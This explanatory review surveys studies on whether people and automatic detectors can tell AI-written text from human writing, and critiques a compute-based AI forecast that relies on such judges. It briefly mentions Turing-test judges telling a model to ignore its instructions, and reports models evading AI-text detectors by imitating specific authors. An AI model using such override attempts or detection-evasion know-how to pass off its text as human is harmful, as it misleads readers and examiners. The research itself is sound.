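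Judges still struggled when they had more time. In a 15-minute version with 205 new participants, GPT-5 with the persona won 59% of its games, Llama with the persona won 56%, and ELIZA won 17%. Most judges in the shorter games relied on small talk or questions about feelings and opinions. The most accurate judges typed something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore them. Few judges did this, and those who did may have been better at the task anyway.

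### Readers who are not looking

Most of these experiments told people that some of the texts or partners might be artificial. People get no such warning in everyday life. In the chat experiment, women scored 85% with a warning and 52% without one, which suggests that a warning can make a large difference.

In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) describe submitting 63 sets of exam answers by GPT-4 to five psychology courses at the University of Reading in summer 2023. They used the names of invented students. They removed reference lists and formatted the essays, but did not otherwise edit the text. The markers also had 1,134 submissions from real students and did not know about the experiment.

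Markers flagged four of the 63 submissions (6%) for any kind of suspected misconduct, and mentioned AI in only two cases. They knew about the risk, because ChatGPT was in the news daily and the department had told staff to look out for answers that seemed too good to be true, covered material from outside the course or cited irrelevant sources. All four flagged submissions were short answers. None of the 17 essays raised suspicion, even though markers could see how closely each one matched existing texts. The AI answers also earned grades about half a degree class higher than those of real students, so markers had little reason to examine them more closely.

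The 6% is a true positive rate in real working conditions and can't be compared with 50%. A participant in an experiment has to choose an answer and loses nothing by being wrong, whereas a marker who flags a script starts a misconduct case against a student. About 5% of the submissions came from the experiment, so a marker who never flagged anything would have been right about 95% of the time if the real students had written their own answers. Scarfe and colleagues think many had not, which is why the study can't provide a false positive rate. Markers may have missed far more AI text than the 59 submissions the researchers know about.

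Book buyers have even less reason to look for AI, but some still complain about it. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Victor Dibia analysed 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers in eight categories. A language model rated how strongly each review suggested that an AI had written the book. About 4.4% of the reviews clearly suggested this. The share was highest for books about generative AI, at 35.1%, though that is only 13 of 37 reviews. Gardening came second with 5.7%.

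Nobody knows whether people or AI wrote these books, so neither error rate can be calculated. Books about generative AI may be AI-written more often, or their subject may make readers more likely to suspect it. The sample is also selective, because Dibia collected the critical reviews that other customers had found most helpful. Readers who suspected AI but didn't mind, or didn't write a review, would not be counted.

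Dibia distinguishes two kinds of suspicion among book reviewers. Some reviewers use "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing, which is poor evidence of who wrote the book. In other cases, several reviewers of the same book independently point to something specific, such as leftover ChatGPT responses or an author who doesn't seem to exist. Those complaints are more convincing, and they often rest on evidence that readers don't get in a standard detection test, where they see only a short passage of text.

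## Experienced readers, and a forecast that depends on them

Ordinary readers do little better than guessing, but a few people recognise AI-written text almost every time. Most of them work with language models regularly. Their skill matters for a 2023 forecast of AI progress, which depends on how much text a trained judge needs to tell that a model wrote it.

### Five readers who were rarely wrong

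In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to judge English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic. For each one, a chat model wrote a counterpart with the same title and subtitle. The freelancers labelled each article as human or AI-written, rated their confidence and explained their decision in a paragraph.

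Five people judged the first set of 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Those who rarely or never used language models for writing scored close to chance, but one who edited AI-written text every day was almost always right. The researchers then recruited four more people with a background similar to that editor's, and they did about as well on the same articles.

The four ordinary readers caught 56.7% of the AI-written articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. Their accuracy was about 52%, as in the GPT-3 experiment. The five experienced readers caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged 3.3%, for an accuracy of about 95%. Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.1 for the ordinary readers and 3.3 for the experienced ones. Yet the ordinary readers were almost as confident (4.0 out of 5 versus 4.4).

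The experienced readers then judged 240 more articles. The AI-written ones came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-Pro, an OpenAI model with stronger reasoning abilities, and some were disguised to avoid detection. The majority vote of the five readers was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, an o1-Pro text they took for human writing. Of the automatic detectors the researchers tried, only Pangram did about as well.

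| Experienced reader | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | Undisguised o1-Pro articles caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 100% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 93.3% |
| Majority vote | 99.3% | 0% | 96.7% |

Individually, the five readers were right about 91% of the time. Voting helped because they noticed different things. Only one spotted that the models kept reusing names, although about two thirds of the GPT-4o and Claude articles mentioned an Emily or a Sarah. Another paid attention to whether the quotations sounded like real speech.

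The third reader caught at least 26 of the 30 AI-written articles in each of the first three sets, but only 5 of the 30 by o1-Pro. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-Pro used both. The second reader, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude set, up from none in the first set. Experience with one model doesn't always carry over to the next, though three other readers who were new to Claude easily caught its articles.

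The ordinary readers made mistakes like those Jakesch and colleagues had found. They took any unusual or elaborate word, or a neutral tone, as a sign of AI, and they expected people to write more grammatically than a model. The experienced readers knew that models overuse words such as "testament" and "crucial" and that people make more grammatical errors. About 53% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary and 36% mentioned sentence structure, such as the habit of listing exactly three things. Many also mentioned a lack of originality or quotations that all sounded alike.

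Five people are too few to show how well experienced readers do in general, especially as the researchers chose them partly for their performance. All the articles were polished American non-fiction. The majority vote wrongly flagged none of the 150 human articles, but its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%. It's also unclear whether using language models made these readers skilled, since people who edit or write for a living may read more carefully anyway. The short training that Clark and colleagues tried raised accuracy to 55% at most, so a few practice texts aren't enough to make people as accurate as these readers.

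### Readers in nine languages

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, tested 19 native speakers of nine languages on 16 datasets, including news, student essays, tweets and Wikipedia articles. All 19 were students or researchers with expertise in language technology. They averaged 87.6% accuracy, with a range of about 50% to 100% across datasets.

Most of these tests showed a human and an AI text side by side, which is easier than judging one text. By signal detection theory, 87.6% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 79% on single texts. Only two datasets used single texts. Accuracy was 80% for Russian academic summaries and 50.1% for Arabic tweets, which were short and in four dialects. Accuracy was also low for Vietnamese Wikipedia articles, at 50.7%, even though they were shown in pairs.

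Readers found the human texts more specific, more varied and richer in cultural detail. They also noticed that AI texts had bullet points and other formatting, while the human ones were often solid blocks of text. Wang and colleagues suggest that human texts may have lost their formatting when people collected and converted them. Some of the readers' accuracy may therefore come from how the datasets were prepared. Many datasets also had only one reader.

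The readers then wrote new instructions telling the models to avoid the differences they had noticed. On the 13 datasets the readers judged again, their average accuracy fell to 72.5%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing between two texts. The readers thought the new texts fully or partly closed the gap in about half of cases. Cultural detail and variety in length and structure remained difficult for the models.

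Both studies are consistent with the near-chance results for ordinary readers. Russell and colleagues had both groups judge the same 60 articles, so the difference came from the readers. Wang and colleagues tested no ordinary readers, and their easier format makes it harder to tell how much of the accuracy came from expertise. If using chat models builds this skill, the average reader should improve as more people write with these models. There is little sign of that so far, since Kalashnikova and colleagues measured only 59% accuracy in 2026.

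### Why larger chat models need not be harder to recognise

A base model learns to predict human text, so a larger one usually writes more like people do. Chat training instead rewards answers that raters prefer, so a larger chat model may follow instructions better and make fewer mistakes without sounding any more like a person.

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, compared base and chat versions of the same models. They gave each model the first 500 words or so of about 12,000 human texts, from academic papers to television scripts, and asked it to write another 500 in the same style. They then counted 66 features of grammar and style to compare the model's text with what the human author wrote next.

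The base versions of Meta's Llama 3 used these features about as often as human authors did, while the chat versions differed much more. All the chat models tended to write in a dense style full of abstract nouns, even when continuing informal speech. GPT-4o used present participle clauses ("leaning on his agility, he dances around the ring") 5.3 times as often as people did. It used "tapestry" about 155 times as often, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts.

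Larger models were no closer to human style. Reinhart and colleagues compared the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and GPT-4o with its smaller version, and found mostly the same stylistic habits in each pair. A simple statistical classifier distinguished the Llama base models' text from human writing about 75% of the time. For the chat models, its accuracy was typically above 90%.

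Experience matters partly because a judge who doesn't know these habits can't use them as evidence, as with Hashimoto and colleagues' one-sentence model. A single "tapestry" will make an editor who sees the word every day suspicious, but it proves little to someone who has never noticed it.

Other comparisons of style had similar results. In the 2025 study *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, a base version of Llama 3.1 best matched human variation. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven chat models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters on five kinds of writing. All seven differed from people, and which came closest depended on the kind of writing, not on model size. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, each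 kept a recognisable style even when imitating particular people's reviews.

All these studies measured style with programs, not readers, and programs can also miss AI text. In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published a test of three commercial detectors on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the request was plain, such as for a short story about a lost dog, the detectors missed at most 1% of the AI texts. When the models imitated a specific author whose work they had been shown, the detectors missed 10%, 11% and 18%. They missed the most in scientific writing, at 24% to 29%.

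Epoch AI used 99 authors and passages of about 500 words. Two detectors never flagged any of the 495 human passages, and the third flagged 4%. The detectors could therefore recognise the models' default style very reliably, but the models could partly avoid that style. The test had no human readers, so it's unknown whether people like the five in the study by Russell and colleagues would have caught the texts the detectors missed.

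### A forecast based on a trained judge

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), Epoch researchers Barnett and Besiroglu proposed using the difficulty of telling a model's text from human writing to forecast when AI would transform the economy. Their method, the Direct Approach, aims to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

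The main premise is that if nobody can tell a model's work from that of the people it imitates, the model must be at least as competent as they are. If an expert could read an entire scientific paper and not be able to tell whether a scientist or a model wrote it, the model could presumably do science. The premise holds only if the judge can recognise bad science. Ordinary readers couldn't tell GPT-3's news articles from human-written ones, even though GPT-3 couldn't do a reporter's job.

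The calculation starts with the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts human text. The loss has two parts:

loss per token = unpredictability of human text + divergence per token.

Even a perfect model couldn't always predict the next word, because people can continue a text in many ways. The divergence is the extra error from the model's imperfect imitation. It is measured in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. Divergence adds up as the judge reads more, unlike total variation distance, which limits accuracy on a single text.

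A scaling law, fitted to the results of training many models, predicts how the loss falls as models and their training data grow. Barnett and Besiroglu used the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind published in 2022. It includes an estimate of the unpredictable part of the loss, and subtracting that from the predicted loss gives the divergence for a model of any size.

The next step is to work out how much text a judge needs. An ideal judge, who knows both sets of probabilities, starts with even odds and updates them after every token. On average, each token moves the logarithm of the odds towards the right answer by an amount equal to the divergence. The judge stops on reaching the chosen level of confidence, c:

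tokens needed ≈ (2c − 1) × ln(c / (1 − c)) / divergence per token.

For 90% confidence, the odds must reach 9 to 1, which is a log-odds of ln 9, or about 2.2. The judge will stop at the wrong answer 10% of the time, so the log-odds move towards the right answer by an average of (0.9 − 0.1) × 2.2, or about 1.76. If the divergence is 0.1 nats per token, an ideal judge needs about 18 tokens, roughly one sentence.

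People need more text than an ideal judge does. Barnett and Besiroglu assumed that a human judge makes the same updates as an ideal one, but divided by a constant, the slowdown factor. With a factor of 53, the human judge in this example needs about 930 tokens instead of 18.

In the interactive version of the forecast, Epoch AI based the factor of 53 on an internal poll, not an experiment. The poll's median was 53.1, with a range from 9.84 at the 15th percentile to 290 at the 85th. Epoch called the factor perhaps the most subjective number in the model and acknowledged that reliable data didn't exist. With this range, a judge in the example above might need as few as 170 tokens, about a paragraph, or as many as 5,100, which is most of a typical scientific paper (about 5,600 tokens by Epoch's estimate).

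Epoch combined the method with projections of spending, computer hardware and better algorithms. The final version gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median of 2029. *Now THIS is forecasting*, a 2024 explanation of the method by the research group Convergence Analysis, started from settings that gave a median of 2033. Changing the slowdown factor to between 2 and 5, which assumes better judges, moved the median to 2076. The forecast is later because a model has to imitate people more closely to fool better judges.

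### Objections and attempts to measure the factor

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called the approach elegant but doubted that human judges are simply slow, since slow judges could notice this and adjust for it. Sempere thought it more likely that people also mistake which way some evidence points.

The studies of ordinary readers support this objection. People who treat rare words as a sign of AI can become more confident in the wrong answer as they read. Readers in the poetry experiment scored below chance, which no positive slowdown factor can produce. Barnett and Besiroglu were thinking of trained experts, who should make fewer such mistakes, but o1-Pro's informal style still consistently misled one of the five experienced readers.

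Sempere also pointed out that a model might write almost perfectly but occasionally produce text that is clearly machine-written. Evidence would then arrive in sudden jumps, but the formula assumes that the judge stops close to the chosen level of confidence. It also assumes that a long enough sample of text is typical of its source, which may not be true of papers that report new discoveries.

The scaling law is another source of doubt. DeepMind fitted it to internet text, and Convergence Analysis asked whether it would hold for scientific writing or for far larger models. Epoch researchers tried to reproduce the law in 2024 and found inconsistencies. Their corrected numbers moved the median in a related version of the forecast from 2054 to 2044.

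The law also describes base models, while most people use chat models. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) used several models to compare how predictable human-written and AI-written stories were. Chat training widened the gap between the two in at least 18 of 22 comparisons. Judging by a base model's loss can therefore make the chat version seem harder to recognise than it is.

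Barnett and Besiroglu answer some of these objections by saying that the method gives an upper bound on the computation needed. A model can be competent even if people can tell it from a person, just as a program can play Go brilliantly in a style no human would use. Epoch AI called the bound "soft" and shifted its estimates towards less computation to allow for easier routes to transformative AI.

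This is a good answer to the objection that chat models are easy to recognise, since they don't need to pass as human to be useful. But it doesn't help if the slowdown factor is wrong. If judges are better than the poll indicated, a model needs more computation to fool them, and the calculated upper bound is too low.

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the factor. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop once they were 90% sure whether a human or an AI wrote it. They would be rewarded for speed and for judging their own confidence correctly. The researchers would compare how much text the volunteers needed with how much an ideal judge would need. The study by Russell and colleagues can't replace this experiment, because its readers saw whole articles and nobody knows the divergence of the models involved.

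The only later estimate seems to be a rough one in Liu (2024), *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*. Liu noted that the proposed experiment would be difficult because nobody can calculate exactly how likely people are to write a given text. Using two language models instead, whose probabilities are known, would avoid the problem.

Liu first estimated the slowdown factor using results from *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or an AI. Players were right 60% to 70% of the time after reading about 30 to 50 tokens, which implies that they gained 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. Liu estimated that an ideal judge would have gained 0.14 nats per token from GPT-4, which gives a slowdown factor of 5 to 14.

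That is well below the poll's median of 53, but the calculation is fragile because the game used several models, players could ask questions, and the figure of 0.14 relies on a guess about GPT-4's training and on a scaling law for base models.

Liu calculated that, with a factor of 10 and no improvement in algorithms, a scaled-up GPT able to write convincing scientific papers would cost about 200 years of global economic output, and concluded that the first human-level AI could not be a larger GPT.
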